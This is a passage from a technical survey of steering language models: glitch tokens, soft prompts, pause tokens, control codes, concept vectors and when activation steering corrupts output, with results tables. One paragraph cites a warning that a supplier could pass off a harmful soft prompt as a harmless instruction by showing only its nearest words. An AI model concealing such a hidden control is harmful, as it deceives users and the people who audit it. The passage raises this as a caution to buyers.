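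"Glitch tokens" seem to support the first two steps. These are vocabulary entries that make a model produce nonsense because they appeared rarely or never in its training data.

### Glitch tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text before they train the model. A string that is common in that collection but rare in the model's training data gets a token that the model hardly ever processes during training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens "under-trained" and reserves "untrained" for tokens that clearly never appeared in the training data.

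In models that use separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens, a token's input embedding learns only from text that contains the token. At every other step, the only thing that can change it is weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly throughout training. With a constant learning rate η and weight decay w, an embedding that never appears has its length multiplied by

(1 − ηw)ᵗ

after t steps. If η is 0.0003 and w is 0.1, about 5% of the original length remains after 100,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore use short input embeddings to find suspect tokens. They then test the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

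Typically, 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary fails this test. Llama 3 8B has 556 confirmed cases among its 128,256 tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B has 10 among about 50,000, probably because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data. The token that gave the paper its name, "SolidGoldMagikarp", fails in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2.

The test shows that a model handles a token badly when nobody has trained its embedding. It is also partly a test of writing, which a steering token never has to pass. At each training step, the output embedding of a token that is never the right answer changes by

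−η · p · h,

where p is the probability the model gave the token and h is the model's final activation. Training thus teaches the model not to write the token, and it could fail the repetition test for this reason even if the model could read it.

Steering tokens and glitch tokens differ in how much their embeddings have been trained. The table shows this separately from whether the model's other weights learned to use each token.

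| Kind of token | Training of its embedding | Training of the model's other weights with it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained vocabulary token | none, apart from weight decay | none |
| Under-trained vocabulary token | very little | very little |
| Steering token | thousands of examples | none |
| Token added before pretraining | extensive | extensive |

Vocabularies also contain reserved tokens, which let developers add new functions later without changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that some marker tokens they expected to be untrained had apparently appeared in training, probably because web pages and code about language models mention them. A developer who uses a reserved token for steering should therefore overwrite its old embedding before training the new one.

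### Training an embedding for a frozen model

A frozen model computes some response to any vector, including one that was absent from pretraining. Gradient descent can often find a vector that produces the response the developer wants, as shown by steering tokens that are about as reliable as written instructions.

Radevski and colleagues start the composition token at zero, roughly where weight decay leaves an untrained token, and after training it still makes steering tokens work together. A vector can therefore start out as meaningless to the model as a glitch token and become useful even when only the vector is trained.

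Finding a useful vector was harder in older and smaller models. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trained soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors for five sizes of Google's T5 model. Most sizes needed more than one vector to perform well, but the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gave strong results with one. Smaller models also did much better when the vectors started as the embeddings of common words or of the possible answers than when they started at random. This difference disappeared in the largest model.

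### How word-like trained vectors are

Lester and colleagues also looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector. The five nearest were often variants of one word, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", or near-synonyms, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors from the embedding space didn't show such clusters, which suggests that training had moved the soft prompts toward word-like directions. Soft prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, were often near words like "science" and "engineering".

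This result is evidence against the claim that a trained embedding must be unlike anything the model has read. However, the comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a vector could point in the same direction as "technology" and still be several times longer than any word's embedding. The vectors also made little sense when read in order as words, so the model wasn't receiving a hidden sentence.

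Being close to a word doesn't mean acting like it, either. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately searched for soft prompts that performed a task while resembling unrelated text. They used GPT-2 Large and trained each soft prompt p to minimise

(loss on the task) + γ × ‖p − E(text)‖² / L,

where E(text) is the sequence of embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the soft prompt towards that text. They used 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. To read a soft prompt back as words, they replaced each vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding had the highest dot product with it.

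The table gives results for γ = 0.01. The last column shows how well the words read back from the soft prompt matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Match with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
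| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer required | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though the words nearest to its vectors formed an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. On average, soft prompts that resembled a correct description of their task lost about as much accuracy as those that resembled irrelevant text.

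Khashabi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Each word has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors have that word as their nearest neighbour, and a deep network can turn small differences between those vectors into large differences in output. On two-class reviews, the penalty reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest. With prompts of only four vectors, it was hard to match the text closely and keep the accuracy. The experiments don't cover a single vector, so it may be harder for a lone steering token to perform its function while staying closest to an unrelated word.

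These results weaken the brittleness argument, because a developer can find effective soft prompts close to ordinary embeddings with little loss of accuracy. But they also weaken the idea that a token is safe if it stays near real words. The model's behaviour on the word "conclusion" doesn't predict its behaviour on a vector close to that word's embedding. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a supplier could pass off a harmful soft prompt as a harmless instruction by showing customers only its nearest words. Someone buying or sharing steering tokens would therefore have to test how the tokens affect the model.

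The penalty pulled these soft prompts towards the chosen texts, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Akar's soft-token suffixes for German were optimised without such a penalty, and they also depended on how their vectors differed from those of words.

### When the model's habits get in the way

Trained prompts clearly failed in some of the T5 experiments by Lester and colleagues. T5's original training replaces short spans of a text with numbered markers, and the model has to output the missing spans, each preceded by its marker. During this training, the input therefore always contains markers, and the target output always begins with one.

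Lester and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning could easily stop the model from producing the markers but that a soft prompt couldn't, because the weights that produce them stay frozen. They trained soft prompts for eight language-understanding tasks in three settings: on the original model, on the original model with a marker added to the start of every correct answer, and on a model first trained further to continue ordinary text.

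On the original model, soft prompts worked well for only the smallest and largest of the five sizes. The three middle sizes did worse than the smallest. On many tasks they never learned to write one of the permitted answers and so scored zero, mostly copying part of the input or writing nothing. Three repeated runs gave similar results, so chance doesn't explain the failure. Adding markers to the answers barely helped. After further training on ordinary text for up to 100,000 steps, equal to 10% of the original training, soft prompts worked reliably at every size.

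The failure came from a mismatch between the model's training and the task. The novelty of the trained vectors can't explain it, because the extra training used ordinary text without soft prompts, so the vectors were just as new to the adapted models as to the original ones. The extra training changed how the models processed and generated ordinary text.

Current chat models can read and write ordinary text, so they don't have this problem. A similar one could arise if a steering token had to make a model do something its training strongly discourages, such as writing in a format it has almost never produced. A token trained to imitate a written instruction is unlikely to work where the instruction itself fails.

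### Pause tokens

Pause tokens provide better evidence for the value of pretraining. They give a model extra positions to compute with before it answers. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) used one new token with a learned embedding and appended 10 or 50 copies of it to each question. They ignored the model's output until after the last copy. The copies contain no information about the question, but the model can attend to the question from each of them and use the results when it starts to answer.

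They trained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. One version was pretrained only on ordinary text. For another, they inserted pause tokens at random places in the text, so that pauses made up 10% of each sequence, but didn't train the model to predict them. They then fine-tuned both versions with pauses on individual tasks. As a baseline, they also fine-tuned the ordinary version without pauses. The table gives the scores on five of the nine tasks. The middle columns show the model trained with pauses only in fine-tuning, and the last two show the model trained with them in both stages.

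| Task | No pauses | 10 pauses, fine-tuning only | 50 pauses, fine-tuning only | 10 pauses, both stages | 50 pauses, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
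| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

Using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved eight of the nine tasks, while using them in fine-tuning alone gave smaller gains on about five and sometimes made results worse. The differences on school maths are close to the variation between runs, but the gain on SQuAD is much larger than that. A model pretrained with pauses but not given them afterwards scored only 38.4 on SQuAD, so most of the gain came from using the pauses when answering. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which is hard to undo with later training.

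In this case, adding a new token late works much worse than adding it early. The result doesn't transfer directly to steering tokens, because Goyal and colleagues updated all the model's weights in every version and never tested a frozen model. Benefiting from a pause token also requires the model to learn a new way of spreading its work over blank positions, whereas obeying a steering token for Spanish only requires what it already does when it reads "Answer in Spanish".

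The distinction suggests that tokens added after pretraining should be good at triggering abilities the model already has and bad at creating new ones. Radevski and colleagues' 15 behaviours all rely on existing abilities, since the frozen model has to show each behaviour in response to words before it can serve as a teacher.

Early exposure can also make a model depend on the new token. Goyal and colleagues trained a model with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning. It still performed well with half as many pauses at test time, but its performance dropped drastically with none. A frozen model with a steering token doesn't have this problem, because without the token it is exactly the original model.

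### Transfer to new contexts

Training on a narrow set of prompts is the most plausible source of brittleness. Lester and colleagues tested this by comparing soft prompts with fine-tuning all the model's weights. They trained with each method on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, then tested on question sets from other sources without further training. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

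| Test set | Source of the text | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

The soft prompts matched fine-tuning on the original questions. They did better on four of the six new sets, with by far the largest gain on textbooks, and slightly worse on the other two. In a second test, a soft prompt trained to spot duplicate questions on a website reached 76.3% accuracy at identifying paraphrases in news articles, compared with 73.1% for fine-tuning. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the two methods scored almost the same.

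Lester and colleagues think frozen weights help because training can't overwrite the model's general understanding of language with quirks of the training set. If so, steering tokens should have the same advantage, since they also leave the weights unchanged. But Lester and colleagues compared transfer only with fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a soft prompt transfers as well as a written instruction or a steering vector, the alternatives a developer would usually consider.

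Radevski and colleagues tested their steering tokens on questions that weren't used in training, but both sets of questions came from the same collection of dialogues. The ten paraphrases of each instruction don't add variety of context either, because they change only what the teacher reads, not what the student reads. The results are good evidence that a token for Spanish works on new questions of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it works after a 50-page contract or a block of code.

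A long conversation also changes the context. During training, the only text after the steering token is the answer (and any template tokens that introduce it). If the developer inserts the token once at the start of a chat, it has to keep steering the model through later user messages, which never followed it in training. The developer could insert it again after each user message, so that the answer follows it as in training, but the earlier copies would remain in the context. Changing the chat template has a similar effect because it puts different tokens around the steering token.

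One natural remedy is to train the tokens in varied contexts. Zhang and colleagues found that soft prompts combined better when they had been trained with text from other questions in front of them. A developer could likewise train steering tokens after long documents, in the middle of conversations and under several templates. The self-distillation method needs no new kind of data for this, because the developer can give the teacher the written instruction in each of those contexts.

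Updates to the model are harder to prepare for. Let L(e, θ) be the loss with steering token e and model weights θ. Training sets e so that small changes to e no longer reduce the loss. If an update changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by about

∇_θL · Δ,

where ∇_θL measures how the loss responds to each weight. Nothing in the training of e makes this product small. A written instruction comes with no guarantee either, but developers usually train new versions of a chat model on written instructions, which tends to preserve the response to them. They wouldn't train on another developer's private token unless that developer supplied examples. After a small update, the old embedding might still be a good starting point for retraining. A developer who relies on steering tokens should in any case rerun the behaviour tests after every update.

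### Control codes and tagged data

A laboratory that trains its own model can avoid the problem by including the signal in pretraining. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this with control codes, which are labels placed in front of the training text. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text from sources such as Wikipedia, product reviews, out-of-copyright books and the discussion site Reddit. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and made the source's code the first token of each one. If c is the code and x₁, …, xₙ is the text, the loss for one sequence is

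−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c).

Every word the model learns to predict therefore comes with a code that helps predict it, and training adjusts the weights to use the code. When Keskar and colleagues gave the model the opening words "A knife", it wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when given the code for horror, and a review of a kitchen tool with a rating of 4.0 when given the code for reviews.

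The labels came from information that already accompanied the text, so nobody had to annotate it by hand. For general web pages, Keskar and colleagues put the page's address before the text. The model learned how parts of an address relate to the text that follows, so a user could control the output by inventing an address with a new date or topic.

Some codes also worked in combinations that didn't occur in training. The model produced a coherent translation when Keskar and colleagues combined a code for translation with one for a forum about diets. It also continued a French opening under the code for a politics forum, although they found no French examples from that forum in the training data. They don't report how often such combinations failed, but these examples show that a model can respond sensibly to a familiar code in an unfamiliar context, where a steering token also has to work.

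The main disadvantage is that a developer must choose the codes before an expensive training run. Keskar and colleagues' run took about two weeks on 256 processor cores built for machine learning. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) acknowledges that this kind of training produces high-quality text but objects that it restricts a large model to the codes in its data. A code for a whole source also combines many properties. The reviews code brings in opinions, star ratings and shopping, so it works poorly for someone who only wants an informal tone.

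### Learning concepts as extra positions

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) introduced continuous concept mixing, which gives the model a new signal at every token, whereas control codes apply to a whole text. The paper also provides a rare comparison between giving a vector its own position and adding it to an existing activation.

The method takes its concepts from GPT-2, a small pretrained model with 124 million parameters. A network called a sparse autoencoder describes each of GPT-2's activations using a few concepts from a set of 32,768. For every token in the training text, Tack and colleagues select the four concepts that most influence GPT-2's prediction of the next word. They estimate this influence by multiplying each concept's value by the gradient of the prediction loss.

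The new model learns to predict these four concepts from its own activation h while it also learns to predict the next word. A trained layer compresses its strongest concept predictions into one vector ĉ, and the model places this vector at a new position after the token. The sequence that enters the remaining layers is therefore

h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂, …, hₜ, ĉₜ.

A 1.38-billion-parameter model matched the performance of ordinary pretraining with 21.5% fewer training tokens, but the extra positions increased the computation per token.

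Users can also steer the trained model by raising or lowering a predicted concept. Tack and colleagues gave the model the words "The best platform for buying tickets is the". When they raised a concept related to web addresses, the model named Ticketmaster's website. Raising one related to months and years made it mention the end of the year and then produce garbled text. They give examples like these but no success rates, so how reliably the method steers the model is unknown.

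To compare placements, Tack and colleagues trained a second version that adds the concept vector to the token's activation:

hₜ ← hₜ + ĉₜ.

Both versions used a model with 69 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Each did better than ordinary pretraining, and the version with separate positions did best. The graph of this result gives no exact values, but the main results suggest how large the difference could be. At the same model size and amount of training, perplexity on the pretraining data was 25.3 for ordinary pretraining and 24.7 with concepts at separate positions. If the graph shows equivalent runs, adding the vectors gave a perplexity between these two, so using separate positions instead lowered perplexity by less than 0.6.

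Tack and colleagues believe a separate position helps the model recognise and use the concept. Extra computation is another possible reason. The 69-million-parameter model has eight layers and predicts concepts at the fourth, so giving concepts their own positions doubles the number of positions the last four layers process. This takes roughly 50% more computation than adding the vectors.

A different comparison did control for computation. Inserting pause tokens at the same layer, one for every token of text, worked less well than inserting concept vectors, so the content of the vectors must matter. But we can't tell from this how much of the gap between inserting and adding vectors comes from the extra positions. A fairer comparison would use a model that adds the concept vector and also gets a blank position after each token.

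In the experiment, each model's weights also adapt to the chosen placement from the start of training. A small model that has learned to use concepts at every second position may benefit from that arrangement, while a frozen model has learned only from ordinary text. The result supports separate positions for developers who can pretrain a model with them, but the advantage might disappear or reverse when a developer adds a signal to a finished model.

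## Activations pushed outside their usual range

Steering tokens and steering vectors both cause a distribution shift. A steering token is an unfamiliar input at its own position, while a steering vector creates unfamiliar activations at positions the model also needs for content, even when the words there are common. For example, the word "penguins" appeared many times in pretraining, but probably no text ever gave it the activation it has after a developer adds a large vector at layer 12.

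### What happens to one activation

If a developer adds a perpendicular vector of length s to an activation of length 50, the sum has length √(50² + s²). The next layer rescales this sum to a roughly standard length before using it, so the original content shrinks to 50/√(50² + s²) of the size it would have had without the added vector.

| Length of added vector | Length of the sum | Original content left after rescaling |
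|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0 | 98% |
| 25 | 55.9 | 89% |
| 50 | 70.7 | 71% |
| 100 | 111.8 | 45% |
| 250 | 255.0 | 20% |

Adding a vector a fifth as long as the activation removes almost none of the activation's content, but adding one of equal length removes 29%. This may be why steering often seems harmless over a range of strengths and then fails quickly.

The extra length also reduces the later layers' influence on the final prediction, including any influence that might have corrected the shift. Their input is rescaled, so what they add to the residual stream stays about the same size even when the activation is longer. An addition of length 10 is 20% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 14% as long as one of length 70.7.

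Checking only an activation's length can miss unusual activations. If an activation and the vector added to it both have length 50 and the cosine between them is −0.5, the sum also has length 50 but points 60 degrees away from the original activation.

### How the shift spreads

Adding a vector to every token at layer 12 shifts each generated token twice. The vector changes the token's own activation, and the higher layers then attend to cached keys and values from earlier tokens that were also shifted.

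Attention weights sum to one, so if every position's value has the same shift, the head's output has the full shift. A shift at only one position, receiving 6% of the attention, adds just 6% of itself to the output. Rescaling also limits the harm from a single position, so even an enormous vector can only wipe out the content there, and the rest of the prompt remains readable.

The shift reaches the layers before the edit through the generated text. If steering makes the model choose an odd word, every layer processes that word at the next step. Odd words can make more odd words likely, so an answer may keep getting worse even though the steering strength stays the same.

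### Where output breaks down

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give rough estimates of the steering strengths at which output breaks down in two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. They used difference-of-means vectors for concepts from AxBench and answers of up to 32 tokens. A judge model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and agreed with a human on 94% of 102 answers. The table gives the lowest strength at which most cases began to produce corrupted text.

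| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

These strengths are multiples of each steering vector, and a strength of 1 adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept. Steering every token at a strength of 3 is enough to corrupt the text, but a single prompt token can be steered at a strength of 50 or more without corrupting it. This 50 is a multiplier and is unrelated to the activation length of 50 above.

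Zhu and Zhu derived a formula for how steering strength trades off against the number of positions steered, which offers one possible explanation of the gap. It predicts that a strength of 5 at every prompt token matches a strength of 50 at the last token if the last token gets a tenth of the prompt's attention. For Llama 2, the last token's share would have to be a sixteenth. Both shares are plausible, but the formula describes attention output and wasn't designed to predict when text breaks down.

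The second row is harder to explain. Every generated token receives the vector, so the model predicts nearly all its words from shifted activations, yet the breakdown strength is the same as for one edit. Steering the prompt tokens lowers the breakdown strength at least tenfold. Disrupting how the model processes the question may therefore do more harm than shifting the tokens it writes, at least in answers this short.

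Steering the prompt and the answer together also seems to do more harm than the separate figures imply. If the two kinds of damage simply added up, the breakdown strength for all tokens would be

1 / (1/5 + 1/50) ≈ 4.5

for Gemma and about 4.7 for Llama 2, but it was 3 for both. This is what one would expect if generated tokens suffer both from their own shift and from the shifted cache. But the thresholds are round numbers that Gao and colleagues chose to set the range of strengths for other experiments, so a difference between 3 and 4.5 is only suggestive.

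An older study suggests that steering generated tokens does more harm. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) used a vector to make models reason step by step. The best strength for Llama 3 8B was 20 when they added the vector once during the prompt, and 1 when they added it at every generation step. For Mistral 7B, the best strengths were 10 and 0.5. At these strengths, the two schedules gave almost the same average accuracy on each model.

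These are the strengths that worked best, not the ones at which text broke down. The layers also differed between schedules. The answers contained worked reasoning, which would usually run well past 32 tokens and give errors more time to build up. Repeating the breakdown test with answers of several hundred tokens would show whether length explains the disagreement.

### The cylindrical account

Gao and colleagues want to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They accept the common assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction, but reject the equally common one that independent concepts can all have perpendicular directions. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of the concepts' directions must overlap.

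For a given prompt, let r be the model's activation without the concept and r_c its activation in a fluent answer that expresses it. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

r_c − r = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

This difference is the axis of the cylinder. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel. For example, if the difference is (4, 0), with (3, 2) coming from the target concept and (1, −2) from everything else, the perpendicular parts are 2 and −2, which add to zero.

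A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely matches the axis for any one of them. It might be (4, 1) or (4, −1), which are equally far from the axis. On this account, (4, 1) brings out the concept sooner because it leans the same way as the target concept, while (4, −1) leans towards the other concepts and may delay or suppress it. A real model has many sideways directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise with a plane, calling the parts that help the concept "sensitive sectors". A developer can't tell from the axis alone where these sectors are, because many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference.

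The account predicts that when a steering vector has a large component perpendicular to the prompt's own axis, the concept appears at lower steering strengths, but so does corrupted text. To test this, Gao and colleagues shrank the perpendicular component of each vector to zero in 25 steps. As predicted, the concept then needed higher strengths to appear, and the text stayed coherent at higher strengths.

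However, shrinking the sideways part also shortens the vector. If a vector is at 60 degrees to the axis, removing its sideways part halves its length. A shorter vector would do less damage whatever its direction. A better control would shorten the whole vector by the same amount without changing its direction.

The mathematics also has an awkward consequence. Gao and colleagues model how easily a vector steers a prompt as proportional to

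sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ,

where θ is the angle between the vector and the axis, and m and n are positive. The formula gives zero when the vector lies exactly along the axis, but they describe this elsewhere as the ideal direction, sufficient to produce the concept. The formula can therefore hold only over a middle range of angles.

Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For individual prompts, they trained vectors of 20 different lengths and found that three directions captured 95% of the variation among them. This is partly a result of the method, because each vector started as a scaled copy of the same difference. They then measured the loss (which is lower when the model favours the target answer) at points around a cylinder built from these directions. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 between sideways directions, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for a cylinder built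 from random directions. The sideways structure is therefore probably real, but on average it affects the loss much less than distance along the axis does.

This account doesn't explain the breakdown strengths. It concerns a vector's direction for a fixed choice of steered tokens, while the table compares different choices of tokens for the same kind of vector. If damage grows with the number of prompt tokens steered, the table would look much the same even if the cylinder didn't exist.

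### Rotating instead of adding

If the problem is that activations grow too long, a developer can turn an activation towards the steering direction without lengthening it. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) use spherical interpolation. For an activation with direction u, a target direction w and an angle ω between them, the new direction is

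[sin((1 − α)ω) / sin ω]·u + [sin(αω) / sin ω]·w.

The activation keeps its original length, and α sets how far it turns, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way to w). Zhu and Zhu tested COAST, another method of this kind.

Rotation keeps later layers' additions at their usual weight relative to the activation, but it doesn't protect the activation's original content. If u and w are perpendicular, an α of 0.5 turns the activation by 45 degrees and leaves 71% of that content. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length also leaves 71% after rescaling, so the next layer receives the same input either way.

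Chen and colleagues found an example of this limit when using vectors to train models rather than to steer finished ones. They injected a vector into the answer tokens during fine-tuning, then tested the model without it. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school maths was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 62.9% with an added vector and 64.1% with a rotation of α = 0.1. With a rotation of α = 1, accuracy fell to zero. The activations kept their normal length, but those for all the answer tokens in an example pointed in the same direction, so the layers above could no longer distinguish the tokens at that point. Accuracy varied much less with the strength of the added vector.

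### Limiting the strength

Capping the vector's length relative to the activation's is simpler. At placeholder tokens, Karvonen and colleagues add a vector exactly as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, this leaves 71% of the activation's original content. The loss matters less at a placeholder, which has little content, than it would at a word of the user's question.

The cap on steering strength also has to depend on which tokens the vector is added to. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a strength of 10 would have been well below the breakdown point for a vector added only at the last prompt token, but far above it for one added at every token. A contextual gate can lower the average strength further by steering only the activations that need it.

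Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, limit a vector's effect on the output instead of its length. They work out how much a steering direction e would raise each word's score if it went straight to the output, then set the strength to

γ = τ / (largest rise for any word),

where τ is the same target for every concept. If one concept's direction raises its favourite word by 0.5 per unit of strength and another's by 0.25, a target of 2 gives them strengths of 4 and 8. This makes concepts comparable without tuning each one. But the concept with the weaker link to the output gets a vector twice as long, so equal effects on the output can mean unequal shifts inside the model. Madsen and colleagues also add the vector at every layer from a chosen one upwards, so the total push can be much larger than γ.

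Another possible limit, based on Gao and colleagues' experiment, is to remove the part of the vector that is sideways to the prompt's axis. But to find that axis, a developer has to run the model both with and without a written instruction, and it would usually be easier to keep the instruction.

### Training a model to respond to vectors

A developer can also keep the vectors as they are and train the model to work with them. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. This kind of model starts with a block of mask tokens and replaces them with text over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Steerling also has a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts, each with a learned vector. To steer the model, a developer adds a concept's vector at the positions that are still masked.

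Steering worked poorly after pretraining, even though the vectors were part of the model. For about a third of the concepts tested, the concept layer did not respond at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to distribution shift, because the model had not been trained with injected vectors.

They therefore added four short steering phases to the next stage of training, each one pass over about 400 million tokens labelled with the concepts they express. During these phases, they injected a concept's vector at masked positions where the missing word expressed that concept, and minimised

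loss = (usual loss for filling in words) − log k − log p,

averaged over those positions for the last two terms. Here k is the concept layer's activation for the injected concept, between 0 and 1, and p is the total probability the model gives to words typical of it. The second term teaches the model to register the vector, and the third teaches it to write accordingly.

Madsen and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens of further training with and without these phases to isolate their effect. A judge model scored the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2 each, and the last column of the table is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

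| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, written prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, vector | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Further training without steering phases, vector | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Further training with steering phases, vector | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |

The further training itself raised the concept score by 0.136, while the steering phases added only 0.036. The steering phases mainly raised quality, by 0.150, as one would expect if unfamiliar activations had been damaging the text. They changed accuracy on five standard tests by at most 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so learning to respond to vectors didn't noticeably weaken the model's ordinary abilities.

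The result doesn't prove that familiarity helped. The steering loss also directly rewards the model for writing words typical of the concept, which could improve its answers even if the injected activations had never been a problem. A control run with the vectors injected but only the usual loss would separate these effects. The full training run also ended with a lower quality score than the ablation, 1.064, perhaps because its data differed or because much more ordinary training followed the steering phases.

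Chen and colleagues' results suggest that exposure to a vector during training isn't enough to make a model perform well with it at test time. When they added the vector at test time to a model fine-tuned with it, performance got worse. Their training was meant to teach the model better answers, with the vector as a temporary aid, whereas Steerling's training rewarded it for responding to the vector.

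It's uncertain how well Steerling's results carry over to models that write from left to right. Steerling adds the vector at masked positions, which have no word yet and so are closer to placeholders than to words of the prompt. It stops adding the vector at a position once the model fills it in. A left-to-right model with full-sequence steering instead keeps the shifted activations of finished words in its cache.

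### Comparing the two shifts

Using a steering token limits the shift in a way that full-sequence steering does not. However unusual the token's activations are, they occupy a separate position from the words of the question and can affect the answer only through the token's share of attention.

However, that share can be large, so the limit is weaker than it looks. Adding a vector only within the prompt also narrows the gap between the two methods, because it directly shifts activations at only a few positions. Training moves both steering-token embeddings and vectors away from values that garble the text on the training questions.

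### Whether distance predicts failure

If unusual activations cause failures, measuring how unusual an activation is might help predict them. The same model following a written instruction is a better baseline than the unsteered model, since a model that switches to Spanish should have different activations. The measure should also account for how much activations normally vary in each direction. A shift of 10 is ordinary in a direction where the standard deviation is 20, but extreme where it is 1.

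There is some evidence that distance matters for steering vectors. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, text broke down sooner when the vector strayed farther from the line between the unsteered activation and the instructed one, though the vector's length also changed. Gurgurov and colleagues found that jointly trained gates scored much higher than constant vectors and kept the model's predictions closer to those of a prompted model. Both results compare averages across settings, so they don't show that distance predicts which individual answers will fail.

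Getting close to the target activations doesn't guarantee success either. Some of Akar's suffixes for refusal did so, but the model still didn't refuse. Gao and colleagues also checked whether prompts with similar axes need similar steering strengths before a concept appears. They found almost no correlation (−0.034, and 0.019 at one layer of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B).

Distance from ordinary embeddings is an even weaker guide to whether a token works. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that worked well even when they stayed close to text unrelated to their task, while Akar's soft tokens worked only because of how they differed from real words.

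Distance is therefore more useful for detecting that a particular vector is too strong than for choosing between tokens and vectors. To compare the two methods, an experimenter would need to tune both to produce a behaviour equally often, measure how far each answer's activations are from those of a prompted model, and check whether the wrong answers have the most distant activations.
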